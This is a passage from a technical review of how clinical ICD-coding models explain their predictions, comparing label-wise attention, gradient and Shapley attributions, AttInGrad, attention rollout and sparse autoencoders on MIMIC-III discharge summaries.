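| HAN | Medical history (0.34): "a fib" 0.37, "many" 0.28, "chf" 0.21. Discharge diagnosis (0.18): "coumadin" 0.28, "atrial" 0.17, "perforated" 0.13 | The same map; code not predicted |
| HA-GRU | Discharge diagnosis (0.62): "fibrillation" 0.94, "coumadin" 0.06 | Code not predicted |
| HLAN | Discharge diagnosis (0.54): "atrial" 1.00. Medical history (0.18): "a fib" 1.00 | Medical history (0.71): "chf" 1.00 |

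HAN's map contains the evidence for both diagnoses, mixed with words about a perforated bowel and an appendectomy "many" years ago. When the word and sentence weights are multiplied, "chf" gets about 7% of HAN's attention and 71% of HLAN's for heart failure. This is consistent with a shared head diluting each code's evidence, but one note isn't enough to show that dilution is why HAN missed the diagnosis.

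In a fuller display of the same note, HLAN's maps also highlighted "age" and "drugs", which Dong and colleagues consider too general to support a diagnosis. They concluded from reading examples like these that HLAN explains its predictions better. They didn't test faithfulness by deleting the highlighted words, or compare the highlights with evidence that coders had marked.

The accuracy results are more reliable, since they are averages over ten training runs. One test used the 50 most common MIMIC-III codes, and another used 20 codes for conditions that put patients at high risk from COVID-19. The training times are for the 50 codes and come from the preprint by Dong, Suárez-Paniagua and colleagues (2020).

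| Model | Micro-F1, 50 codes | Macro-F1, 50 codes | Training time | Micro-F1, 20 codes | Macro-F1, 20 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 59.4 | 52.8 | 10 minutes | 75.1 | 62.0 |
| HA-GRU | 57.2 | 49.9 | 30 minutes | 73.4 | 55.8 |
| HLAN | 64.1 | 57.1 | 80 minutes | 74.6 | 56.3 |

On 50 codes, fully separate weights clearly beat fully shared ones. HA-GRU, which separates only half of the attention, did worse than either, and its results varied a good deal from run to run.

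On 20 codes, the fully shared model was slightly ahead on micro-F1 and well ahead on macro-F1. Notes in that test had an average of 1.1 of the 20 codes, compared with 5.7 in the 50-code test. A shared head rarely has to divide its attention between codes when most notes have only one relevant code. Dong and colleagues suggest instead that small datasets favour simple models. The 20-code set was also smaller, with 4,574 training notes compared with 8,067, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

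For a patient with metastatic pancreatic cancer, HLAN wrongly predicted the code for cancer that had spread to the lung. Its attention map for that code put a weight of 1.00 on "metastatic" in three passages. About 14% of the training notes contained both "lung" and a form of "metastasis", but only about 2% contained both "pancreatic" and a form of "metastasis". Although the lung code had its own query, that query had learned to attend to a word that is equally good evidence for cancer in other organs. The explanation was still useful because a coder could see at once that none of the highlighted text mentioned the lung.

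### The benefit depends on the number of codes

The 20-code result is part of a wider pattern. On the 50 most common MIMIC-III codes, the max-pooling network slightly outperformed CAML, with a micro-F1 of 62.5 against 61.4. On the full set of about 8,900 codes, CAML led by 53.9 to 41.9. CAML had been tuned for the full set, which probably lowered its score on the smaller one. But Huang and colleagues found a similar trend with two other models: a transformer with one pooled vector trailed LAAT by 6 points on 50 codes and by nearly 17 on the full set.

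They also removed the label-wise attention from PLM-ICD. On the full set, micro-F1 fell from 59.8 to 48.0 and macro-F1 from 10.4 to 4.6. A drop like this is often a good reason to use separate weights, but this one overstates the harm done by sharing alone, because the reduced model has no learned attention over the note at the pooling stage. It takes one vector from each 128-token segment and averages them. An average note has about 2,000 tokens, or 16 segments, so a decisive phrase in one segment reaches the classifier with a weight of about one sixteenth. A single shared query could have given that phrase more weight.

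### What 50 codes cost, and what 9,000 cost

With separate weights, the computation for attention is proportional to the number of codes. For a note of $N$ tokens, with keys of length $d_k$ and values of length $d_v$, scoring the tokens for one code takes $N d_k$ multiplications, and averaging their values takes $N d_v$. CAML takes up to 2,500 tokens, and its keys and values both have length 50. LAAT takes up to 4,000 tokens, and its version for the full code set has keys of length 512 and values of length 1,024. The table uses these sizes for both code counts.

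| For one note of maximum length | 50 codes | 8,921 codes |
|---|---|---|
| CAML: multiplications | 12.5 million | 2.2 billion |
| CAML: attention weights | 125,000 | 22.3 million |
| LAAT: multiplications | 307 million | 54.8 billion |
| LAAT: attention weights | 200,000 | 35.7 million |

LAAT's shared matrix $W$ adds about 2.1 billion multiplications per note, however many codes there are. This is far more than all the separate attention needs with 50 codes, but only a small part of the total with 8,921. A graphics processor can handle this much computation, and Huang and colleagues trained PLM-ICD on the full code set with a single desktop card.

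HLAN needs much more computation and memory because its word weights are separate for each code too. Each code gets its own version of every sentence vector, so the sentence-level recurrent network has to run once per code. With 100 passages per note, the model holds 200 numbers for each passage going into that network and 400 coming out, or 60,000 numbers per code. For 50 codes, that is 12 megabytes per note at four bytes per number. For 8,921 codes, it is 2.1 gigabytes per note. The researchers used batches of 32 notes, which would need nearly 70 gigabytes before counting intermediate results, and their card had 12 gigabytes.

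Dong and colleagues therefore got no HLAN results for the full set of codes, and they advise using it for at most 50 codes on such a card. HA-GRU also ran out of memory in their tests, but the cause was more likely the implementation or the hardware than the design, because HA-GRU's sentence network runs only once per note and Baumel and colleagues had trained it on about 6,500 codes. Once trained, HLAN is fast enough for everyday use. The 50-code version takes less than a third of a second per discharge summary on an ordinary processor.

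### Why rare codes learn poor queries

More memory would not solve the problem of rare codes. In CAML, one note changes the query of code $\ell$ according to the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_\ell} = (\hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell) \sum_n \alpha_{\ell n} \left[ \beta_\ell^\top (h_n - v_\ell) \right] h_n .$$

A code might apply to only three of the 47,724 training notes. The model soon learns to give it a probability near zero for every note, mostly by lowering the offset $b_\ell$. The error on the other 47,721 notes is then close to zero, so they barely change the query. The query therefore has to learn where to look almost entirely from three notes of about 1,500 words each. These intensive-care notes share many words unrelated to the rare disease, and the loss does not distinguish those words from the real evidence.

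The remaining factors slow learning further. If attention starts out spread evenly over 1,500 words, each $\alpha_{\ell n}$ is about 0.0007. The term in square brackets is also small until the output weights $\beta_\ell$ score relevant words differently from irrelevant ones, and those weights must be learned from the same three notes. These factors are also small at first for a common code, but its weights are learned from thousands of notes.

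Baumel and colleagues sorted the codes by frequency into groups of 50 to measure the effect on predictions. As average frequency fell from 12% of training notes to 0.2%, recall dropped much more sharply than precision. The model's errors on rare codes were mostly failures to find them rather than incorrect predictions of them.

The number of training notes does not fully explain how well HLAN predicts a code. Among its 50 codes, one type of coronary bypass operation had 719 training notes and an F1 of 93.8, while a history of tobacco use had 397 notes and an F1 of zero. The passages marked by Beckh and colleagues showed that the wording of a tobacco history varies widely. A query can learn a set phrase from a few hundred notes, but it needs many more when the wording varies this much.

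### Newer designs bring sharing back

Many later models help rare codes by letting them borrow from other codes, and each way of borrowing changes what a code's map means.

*Description-based Label Attention Classifier for Explainable ICD-9 Classification* (Feucht, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that starts each code's query from the words of its official description instead of random numbers, then trains it further. With this method, Longformer, a transformer that accepts long texts, reached a micro-F1 of 0.62 on the 50 common codes, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary classifier without label-wise attention. Codes with similar descriptions start with similar queries, and so with similar attention maps.

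Their work also shows that a shared encoder can make a code's own attention weights meaningless. One variant of the model splits a long note into chunks and averages them position by position, so the vector at position 20 combines the twentieth token of every chunk. A code's weight on that position therefore can't be traced to any single word.

Dong and colleagues instead compute a vector for each code from the lists of codes in the training data, so that codes that often appear together get similar vectors. They use these vectors as the starting values for the queries and output weights. Pneumonia and acute respiratory failure, which appear together in more than 1,500 MIMIC-III notes, therefore begin with similar queries.

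In CAML, this raised macro-F1 on the full code set from 7.0 to 8.6, but it made no significant difference to HLAN. The similarity also lasted through training. In CAML, each code's ten nearest neighbours before and after training overlapped by 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.42 when training began from random values. If the maps for pneumonia and respiratory failure highlight the same words, they may do so because the codes often occur together rather than because the words are evidence for both.

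Other models add information after the attention step. In JointLAAT, the vector $s$ from the category predictions enters every code's logit:

$$z_\ell = \beta_\ell^\top v_\ell + c_\ell^\top s + b_\ell ,$$

where $c_\ell$ holds the code's output weights for the attached vector. Macro-F1 rose from 9.9 to 10.7 and micro-F1 stayed at 57.5, so the gain went to the rarer codes. But the term $c_\ell^\top s$ does not pass through the code's own attention weights. If a chronic meningitis code scores highly mainly because the model recognised the general category of meningitis, the code's map leaves out most of the reason.

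The model in *MHLAT* (Duan, Jiang and Yu, 2023) makes two passes over the note. After the first, it adds a weighted mixture of all the code vectors to every token vector, then computes each code's attention again. In the second pass, the vector at "furosemide" may therefore already contain information about heart failure, kidney disease and cirrhosis, whichever code the user asks about. The second pass raised micro-F1 on the 50 common codes only from 73.7 to 73.9, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the model is weaker on rare codes.

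CoLa-ICD and Liu and Nguyen's model, both from 2026, give each code several sets of attention weights. In CoLa-ICD, "hypertension" and "high blood pressure" can each have a query, though the queries share a matrix. Liu and Nguyen also train their model on two ICD versions, so the shared part of the model learns from both code lists.

With several sets of weights, there is no longer a single attention map for each code. Averaging the maps would give equal prominence to a query that decided the prediction and to one that found nothing, because each set of weights adds up to 1 either way. If the model scores a code by adding up the results of its queries, with output weights $\beta_{\ell k}$ for query $k$, the contribution of token $n$ is

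$$\sum_k \alpha_{\ell k n}\, \beta_{\ell k}^\top h_n .$$

A query whose summary barely affects the logit then adds little colour to the note, however sharply it focuses on one word.

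## Tracing one diagnosis score back to the words of the note

Multiplying attention by support divides a code's logit among positions in the encoder's output, where each vector already contains information from other words. Attribution methods instead treat the whole model, including the encoder, as a function that turns a note into one logit $z_\ell$, and they give each word a number for its influence on that logit. The calculation starts from a single code's output, so the results can differ between codes even if the codes share every attention head.

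### Gradients of a single logit

Let $x_n$ be the vector that the model looks up for token $n$, before the encoder adds any context. The simplest method, input times gradient, multiplies this vector by the gradient of the logit:

$$a_{\ell n} = x_n^\top \frac{\partial z_\ell}{\partial x_n} .$$

The gradient measures how strongly the logit responds to a small change in the vector. A positive result suggests that the word raised the score, and a negative one suggests the opposite. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, gives the numbers for all the words in one backward pass.

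The small model with one shared head has no encoder, so the token vector $h_n$ is also the input. With $s_n$ as the token's attention score, the result has two parts:

$$h_n^\top \frac{\partial z_\ell}{\partial h_n} = \alpha_n\, \beta_\ell^\top h_n + \alpha_n s_n\, \beta_\ell^\top (h_n - v) .$$

The part before the plus sign is the familiar contribution, attention weight times support. The second part reflects the word's effect on the attention weights, which the contribution treats as fixed. All codes share $\alpha_n$ and $s_n$, but $\beta_\ell$ appears in both parts and makes the result specific to the code.

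A gradient is accurate only for tiny changes, and the difference between a word's presence and its absence is not tiny. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight path from an uninformative baseline input $b$, such as a row of mask tokens, to the real note:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{\ell n} = (x_n - b_n)^\top \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_\ell}{\partial x_n}\big(b + t(x-b)\big)\, dt .$$

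The scores add up exactly to $z_\ell(x) - z_\ell(b)$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with an average over a few dozen points.

The choice of baseline affects how the total is divided. *BiPETE* (2025) presents a model that assesses the risk of alcohol and substance use disorders from health records. Its baseline keeps the real record's visit timing, so the scores describe only the medical entries. If the baseline also removed the timing, part of the total would be assigned to it.

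### Hiding words and measuring the effect

Occlusion hides one word at a time and records how far the logit falls. This is the comprehensiveness test applied to a single word. LIME hides many random sets of words instead and fits a linear model to the results. According to *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026), LIME and SHAP both explain a prediction with a sum of the form

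$$g(m) = \phi_0 + \sum_{n} \phi_n m_n ,$$

where $m_n$ is 1 if word $n$ is present and 0 if it is hidden. SHAP sets $\phi_n$ to the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a payout among players. If $z_\ell(S)$ is the logit when only the words in the set $S$ are visible, the value for word $n$ is

$$\phi_{\ell n} = \sum_{S \not\ni n} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[z_\ell(S \cup \{n\}) - z_\ell(S)\big] .$$

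The Shapley value of word $n$ is the average change in the logit when the word appears, over every order in which the words could be revealed. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy all three of these conditions: they add up to the prediction, an absent word gets zero, and a word's score does not fall if the model changes so that the word matters more.

The table shows the results of four methods on the note with "insulin", "furosemide" and "creatinine". The shared attention weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, computed from attention scores of 1.47, 1.34 and 1.00. Integrated gradients uses a baseline of zeros, and an empty note has a logit of zero. The note's actual logits are 1.28 for diabetes and 0.98 for heart failure.

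| Method | Code | insulin | furosemide | creatinine | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | Diabetes | 2.21 | −1.01 | 0.18 | 1.39 |
| Integrated gradients | Diabetes | 1.59 | −0.57 | 0.26 | 1.28 |
| Occlusion | Diabetes | 1.15 | −0.96 | −0.09 | 0.10 |
| Shapley value | Diabetes | 1.90 | −0.90 | 0.28 | 1.28 |
| Input times gradient | Heart failure | −1.07 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Integrated gradients | Heart failure | −0.60 | 1.50 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
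| Occlusion | Heart failure | −0.98 | 1.09 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Shapley value | Heart failure | −0.91 | 1.88 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

All four methods rank "insulin" first for diabetes and "furosemide" first for heart failure, although the two codes have identical attention weights. In the diabetes prediction, only occlusion gives "creatinine" a negative score, because hiding that word frees attention for "insulin". Each method measures something slightly different, so none of these scores is a mistake.

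### What each method costs

Gradient methods need a separate backward pass for every code. For a note with 16 predicted codes, input times gradient takes one forward pass and 16 backward passes, while integrated gradients with 50 points takes 800 backward passes. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) prefers integrated gradients to SHAP and to deleting words because the number of passes does not grow with the length of the record, though each pass takes longer on a longer record.

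Occlusion, which hides words and rescores the note, needs about 2,000 forward passes for a note of 2,000 tokens. Every pass returns the scores of all the codes, so explaining 16 codes need not take more passes than explaining one. LIME also hides words and can reuse its passes in the same way. Exact Shapley values would take $2^N$ passes for a note of $N$ tokens, which is infeasible for any real note, so KernelSHAP estimates them by fitting a weighted linear regression to a sample of masked notes.

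Even with sampling, Edin and colleagues needed around 45 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to explain one discharge summary with LIME or KernelSHAP, so they tested the two methods on only one trained model. Against evidence that coders had marked, LIME's highlights reached an F1 of 36.1 and KernelSHAP's 21.5, while raw attention scored 38.3 on the same model. KernelSHAP has the stronger theory behind it, but it probably estimates the Shapley values poorly because its sample is small compared with the number of possible word sets.

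Fitting a simple model once and reusing it for every note takes less computation. Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained 8,922 linear models, one per code, to imitate the probabilities of DR-CAML, a variant of CAML that also learns from code descriptions. Each linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation for its code. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.79 with DR-CAML's, but the two agreed less well on which codes to predict, with a micro-F1 of 0.416 and a macro-F1 of 0.052. A linear model that only counts words also gives "pneumonia" the same coefficient in "pneumonia" and "no evidence of pneumonia", even if the original model treats them differently.

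Wood-Doughty and colleagues rated explanations with a small classifier that predicted a physician's judgement with 67% accuracy. The classifier rated 65 of the linear models' 99 explanations as informative, compared with 48 for DR-CAML's attention, but this advantage largely disappeared when they allowed for the classifier's uncertainty.

### Why attention rollout cannot tell codes apart

Attention rollout is another attempt to trace a prediction through the encoder, but it uses only attention weights. For each layer $l$, it averages the weight tables of all the heads and adds the identity matrix, which stands for the connection that carries each token's vector past the attention step unchanged. It then multiplies the resulting matrices $\bar A^{(l)}$ together:

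$$\tilde A^{(l)} = \bar A^{(l)}\, \tilde A^{(l-1)} .$$

No term in the rollout formula depends on the diagnosis code. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), rollout produces a single attention distribution that starts from one classification token. If a coding model scores every code from such a token, or from one shared pooling head, rollout would give the same attention map for hypertension and for a broken hip.

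Rollout can depend on the code if the model has label-wise attention. Edin and colleagues multiplied each code's row of pooling weights $A_\ell$ by the encoder's rollout matrix, which gives the map $A_\ell \tilde A^{(L)}$ for an encoder with $L$ layers. The rollout matrix is the same for every code, so the total difference between two codes' maps is never larger than the difference between their pooling weights. For example, suppose a note has two tokens, and one code attends entirely to the first and another entirely to the second. If rollout traces each position 60% to its own token and 40% to the other, the maps become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6).

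On real notes, rollout's highlights had an F1 of only 3.1, compared with 36.6 for the pooling weights alone and 0.4 for random scores. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* describes Chefer's remedy, which weights the attention maps by gradients before combining them. If those gradients are computed from one code's logit, the map depends on that code again.

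### What separates two similar codes

For a shared head, subtracting the logits of two similar codes showed which words favour one over the other, but only at the level of the pooling layer. Attribution extends the comparison through the encoder, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients:

$$x_n^\top \frac{\partial (z_a - z_b)}{\partial x_n} = a_{an} - a_{bn} .$$

Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values have the same property if the baseline and the way of hiding words are the same for both codes. A tool that has already explained both codes can compare them by subtracting one explanation from the other, which takes almost no extra computation.

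Subtraction works only if the scores keep their signs. In the earlier example, "acute" contributed +0.25 to the acute code and −0.25 to the chronic one, and accounted for the whole difference between them. If a method reports only sizes, "acute" gets 0.25 for both codes, and subtracting gives zero. *INTERVenE* (2026), a transformer that predicts medical events from structured records, uses a signed form of input times gradient for each outcome, which suits this comparison. Edin and colleagues used only sizes, so a tool built on their scores would have to subtract the logits before computing the gradient. The comparison should also use logits instead of probabilities, since the sigmoid shrinks the gradient of a code whose probability is near 0 or 1.

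Adding scores across codes, by contrast, removes the information about which word belongs to which diagnosis. In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) explained predictions on MIMIC-III by summing the attributions of all predicted codes into one map. For the three-word note, summing the integrated gradients for diabetes and heart failure gives about 1.0 for "insulin" and 0.9 for "furosemide", which is nearly the pattern of the shared attention weights.

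### AttInGrad

Until 2024, most studies of explainable clinical coding used attention weights without comparing them with other methods. Edin and colleagues made that comparison on PLM-ICD, after changing its last stage to make training more stable. For code $\ell$, with a query $c_\ell$ and shared matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, their version computes

$$A_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(c_\ell (H W_K)^\top\big), \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{layernorm}(A_\ell H W_V)\, w .$$

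Here each row of $H$ is one encoded token, and layernorm rescales the summary to a standard size. The output weights $w$ are the same for all codes, so the query is the only part of the model specific to each code. Codes can therefore differ only through their attention weights, which probably makes attention a stronger method in this comparison than it would be elsewhere. The experiment also provides little direct evidence about attention maps shared between codes, because each code has its own attention weights.

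Attention and input times gradient often disagreed about which tokens mattered, and their errors rarely coincided. Edin and colleagues therefore multiplied them, calling the result AttInGrad:

$$\text{AttInGrad}_{\ell n} = A_{\ell n} \left\| x_n \odot \frac{\partial f_\ell}{\partial x_n} \right\|_2 .$$

The double bars stand for the length of the vector, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $f_\ell$ is the model's output for the code. A token gets a high score only if the code's query attends to its position and the word itself influences the output.

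They trained the standard model ten times from different random starting points, or seeds, and tested it on the 61 stays in the MDACE test set. The table gives averages over the ten seeds. DeepLIFT is a gradient-like method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input. "Attention times its gradient" uses the gradient with respect to the attention weight, not with respect to the word.

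| Method | Evidence F1 | Empty explanations | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.4 | 64.7% | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Attention rollout | 3.1 | 0.0% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT | 31.2 | 9.1% | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Input times gradient | 31.6 | 9.5% | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 5.2% | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Attention times its gradient | 34.8 | 16.0% | 0.77 | 0.28 |
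| Attention | 36.6 | 21.1% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 3.0% | 0.86 | 0.22 |

AttInGrad agreed best with the coders. Attention produced empty explanations, in which no token's score passes the cut-off for highlighting, for about 20% of codes, compared with only 3% for AttInGrad. Integrated gradients was hardly better than input times gradient on F1, despite its extra passes through the model and its guarantee about the sum of its scores.

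The faithfulness results are more mixed. Edin and colleagues masked up to 100 tokens and measured the fall in probability as a share of its original value. Masking AttInGrad's top tokens lowered the probability by 86% on average, the most of any method. But when they kept only the top tokens, the probability fell less with input times gradient (17%) than with AttInGrad (22%). AttInGrad seems best at finding words the prediction depends on, while the gradient methods seem to miss fewer of the words that would be enough to produce it.

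Raw attention did far better than random scores on both measures, so it carries some information about this model's predictions. But Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Interpretable ICD Code Classification with Faithful Sentence Extraction* that attention weights do not faithfully explain this architecture's predictions, and they instead train a sentence extractor jointly with the classifier.

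The averages in the table include codes that the model failed to predict. AttInGrad's F1 was 43.9 for annotated codes that the model predicted and 35.7 for those it missed. Only 0.2% of the explanations for the correctly predicted codes were empty. A coder who sees only predicted codes would therefore get somewhat better highlights than the averages suggest, at least when the prediction is right.

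Reading the highlights reveals problems that don't show up in an F1 score. Beckh and colleagues found that in some cases AttInGrad selected a drug along with the condition, such as "acyclovir" with "shingles". This may reflect what the model used, but a prescription alone doesn't justify a code. The method also scores pieces of words, so a highlight may be just "pirin" from "aspirin". In one note, the tokenizer broke "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" into nine pieces because it was in capitals, and neither of the two models examined identified the relevant pieces.

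### Training the model to ignore irrelevant words

Edin and colleagues also tried to improve the explanations by changing the model. They expected the explanations to highlight fewer irrelevant words if the model was less sensitive to those words, and tested three kinds of robustness training.

Input gradient regularization adds a penalty to the loss $L$:

$$L + \lambda \left\| \frac{\partial L}{\partial X} \right\|_2 ,$$

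where $X$ contains all the input vectors and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss covers every code, so this discourages sensitivity to words in general without targeting any single diagnosis. Projected gradient descent trains the model on notes with small amounts of harmful noise in the token vectors. Token masking hides about 90% of the input and trains a copy of the model to give the same predictions from what remains.

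| Training | F1, attention | F1, input times gradient | F1, AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.6 | 31.6 | 41.5 |
| Input gradient regularization | 37.7 | 33.0 | 41.2 |
| Token masking | 37.0 | 33.1 | 41.9 |
| Projected gradient descent | 35.4 | 31.4 | 39.3 |

Regularization and token masking added only about 1.5 points to input times gradient and made almost no difference to AttInGrad. Projected gradient descent lowered all three scores, though its results varied widely between seeds. Coding accuracy stayed about the same throughout.

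Sufficiency for AttInGrad improved from 0.22 to 0.17 with regularization and to 0.18 with token masking. This is weak evidence of better explanations, because deletion scores also depend on how many words a model uses. Edin and colleagues tried to check whether the robust models relied on fewer words, but their analysis was inconclusive.

Most of the improvement over earlier work therefore came from AttInGrad, not from robustness training. With standard training, AttInGrad scored 41.5, close to the 42.2 for the attention weights of a model trained on evidence marked by coders. AttInGrad still needs some marked evidence, as Beckh and colleagues point out, because Edin and colleagues used such evidence to choose the cut-off score for highlighting text.

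### Attention to punctuation

Across ten models trained with different random seeds, the standard deviation of F1 was 5.3 for attention, 3.2 for AttInGrad and 1.2 for input times gradient. The models had the same design and training data and nearly the same accuracy, so the words highlighted for a coder could depend heavily on the seed.

Much of this variation was related to what Edin and colleagues call special tokens, which contain no letters or digits. Most are punctuation marks, line breaks and leftovers of the tokenizer. They make up 32.2% of the tokens in the test notes but only 5.8% of those in the marked evidence, yet attention often gave them high weights. Across the ten seeds, the share of special tokens among the five highest-scoring tokens correlated with F1 at −0.89 for attention, −0.71 for AttInGrad and −0.50 for input times gradient.

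Comprehensiveness followed the same pattern, with correlations of −0.86 for attention, −0.83 for AttInGrad and zero for input times gradient. With attention and AttInGrad, seeds that gave more weight to punctuation therefore produced explanations that were less faithful as well as less plausible. Ten seeds are few for estimating a correlation, but the results were similar for both measures.

Edin and colleagues suggest that the encoder stores information about the surrounding text at uninformative positions. In "heart failure.", for example, it might store the evidence for heart failure in the full stop's vector, and the code's query would then attend to the full stop. The loss doesn't penalize this because it depends on the prediction, not on where the evidence is stored. A model trained with another seed might store the same information at "failure" and produce a sensible attention map.

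If this is right, an attention map can correctly show where the last layer read its information without showing which words that information came from. AttInGrad, which multiplies attention weight by input-gradient size, would correct this only partly. Suppose the full stop has an attention weight of 0.90 and a gradient size of 0.1, while "failure" has 0.05 and 2.0. The products are 0.09 and 0.10, so "failure" narrowly ranks first. If the attention weights were 0.98 and 0.01 instead, the products would be 0.098 and 0.02, and the full stop would rank first even though the gradient is larger for "failure", the right word.

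To measure how much the special tokens mattered, Edin and colleagues set their attribution scores to zero.

| Method | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.5 | 40.2 |
| Input times gradient | 31.6 | 31.7 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 42.4 |

Attention gained 3.7 points, so highlighted punctuation explains much of its disagreement with the coders. AttInGrad was still 2.2 points ahead, which suggests that it does more than filter out punctuation.

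The test changes the highlights only after the model has finished, and removing tokens that coders rarely mark would raise F1 whatever the reason for the attention. It therefore doesn't establish that the encoder stores evidence at those positions, or that the filtered map is more faithful. If the model does read its evidence at the full stop, removing the full stop from the map hides this without highlighting the words the evidence came from. A direct test would replace the encoded vectors at punctuation marks with vectors from another note and check whether the code's score changed. The encoder could also store evidence at ordinary words such as "the", which this filter would miss.

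### Repeated evidence and unstable highlights

Repeated mentions of a diagnosis also cause trouble for attribution methods that test one word at a time. Suppose "hypertension" appears four times with identical vectors, each with an attention weight of 0.25 and a support of 3. The logit is 3. Hiding any one mention shifts its attention to the other three and leaves the logit at 3, so occlusion gives every mention a score of zero. The Shapley value gives each mention 0.75 because it also accounts for cases where the others are hidden.

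*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradients have a related problem. For a shared head, the part of the gradient that passes through the attention score contains $\beta_\ell^\top(h_n - v)$. With four identical mentions, $v$ equals $h_n$, so that part is zero even though the attention is essential to the prediction. In this tiny model, input times gradient still gives each mention 0.75 through the other part. A deep encoder has a softmax in every head, so gradients can miss much more of a word's influence.

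GIM changes the backward pass to approximate the effect of altering several positions together. It recomputes each softmax with flatter weights, treats the scaling factor in layer normalization as a constant, and halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same word. GIM gave more faithful attributions than existing gradient methods on question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. It is reasonable to expect GIM to help with repeated diagnoses in discharge summaries too, but those tests don't show this because they used general language models rather than clinical coding models.

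Small changes in wording can also alter an explanation. Ivankay and colleagues replaced words in discharge summaries with plausible alternatives, chosen to change the attribution map as much as possible without changing the set of predicted codes. They compared the maps before and after the replacements by cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.00 for integrated gradients, 0.08 for DeepLIFT and 0.70 for attention. Training on altered notes raised the similarity for attention to 0.76 but left integrated gradients at 0.00.

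These are worst cases from maps that summed several codes, so they don't show how often a single diagnosis would get an unstable explanation. Stability alone is not enough to recommend attention, since a map unrelated to the prediction could be perfectly stable.

In *Complete Evidence Extraction with Model Ensembles*, Beckh, Heuser and Rüping (2025) used the variation between seeds to find more of the evidence for a diagnosis. They applied AttInGrad to ten models trained with input gradient regularization and compared the tokens that each one highlighted. On average, two models shared only 52% of the tokens that either one highlighted. Combining the highlights of all ten raised recall of the complete evidence from 0.60 to 0.87 but lowered precision from 0.70 to 0.49. Any four of these models together had higher recall than the best single one. Only 17 test cases had suitable annotations,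 so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The combined highlights help a coder who wants every passage that supports a diagnosis, but they no longer explain one model's prediction. A passage may be highlighted because just one model used it, and that may not be the model whose score the coder is checking.

Even ten models missed some evidence. A coder had marked "glomus vagale tumor" as evidence for code 237.3. Nearly all the models highlighted pieces of related words such as "paragangli" and "vagus", but none highlighted "tumor". Beckh and colleagues suggest that the models missed it because it occurs with too many codes to distinguish this one. A comparison with a similar tumour code should leave "tumor" out for that reason, but a coder justifying 237.3 on its own would still expect to see it.

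## Separating the medical meanings mixed inside a token's representation

When PLM-ICD scores the code for a postoperative wound infection (998.59), some of its highest attention weights can fall on the word "and". Wu and colleagues give this example in *Beyond Label Attention* and argue that the vector at "and" contains information about a wound that failed to heal. The encoder may have stored it there, as it seems to do at punctuation marks. If so, a useful explanation would have to name the vector's medical content, because a coder who saw only the highlighted word would take it for a mistake.

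### Several concepts in one vector

A token's medical meanings are hard to read from its vector because no single coordinate stands for a concept such as "wound". A token vector in PLM-ICD has 768 coordinates, but the notes contain far more medical concepts than that. Storing more concepts in a vector than it has dimensions is called superposition. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the vector space, and these directions overlap.

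Suppose a model has to store three concepts in two dimensions, and gives them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for wound breakdown, (−0.5, 0.87) for depression and (−0.5, −0.87) for pregnancy. The second coordinate is positive for depression and negative for pregnancy, so it doesn't represent a single concept. Researchers call such a coordinate polysemantic.

The concepts are still recoverable when few are present at once. If the vector at "and" is (1, 0), its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Ignoring negative values leaves only wound breakdown. If wound breakdown and depression are both present, the vector is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which identify the right pair but at half strength. If all three concepts are present, the directions cancel to give (0, 0), and the concepts can't be recovered.

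A query for 998.59 that points along (1, 0) will give a high attention score to any token whose vector contains the wound direction, whether the word is "dehiscence" (the reopening of a wound) or "and". The word "and" would get a low score in a note about depression.

Wu and colleagues attribute the odd highlight on "and" to polysemantic coordinates, but superposition alone would not put wound information there. The encoder's attention heads have to move it from other words, and superposition then makes it hard to see what they moved.

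### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find the concept directions without any labels. It rewrites each token vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. First it computes an activation for every entry in the dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (h - b_d) + b_e\big) .$$

Here $W_e$ is a learned matrix, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the vector from the directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation $f_i$:

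$$\hat h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b_d .$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations, averaged over many token vectors:

$$\| h - \hat h \|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

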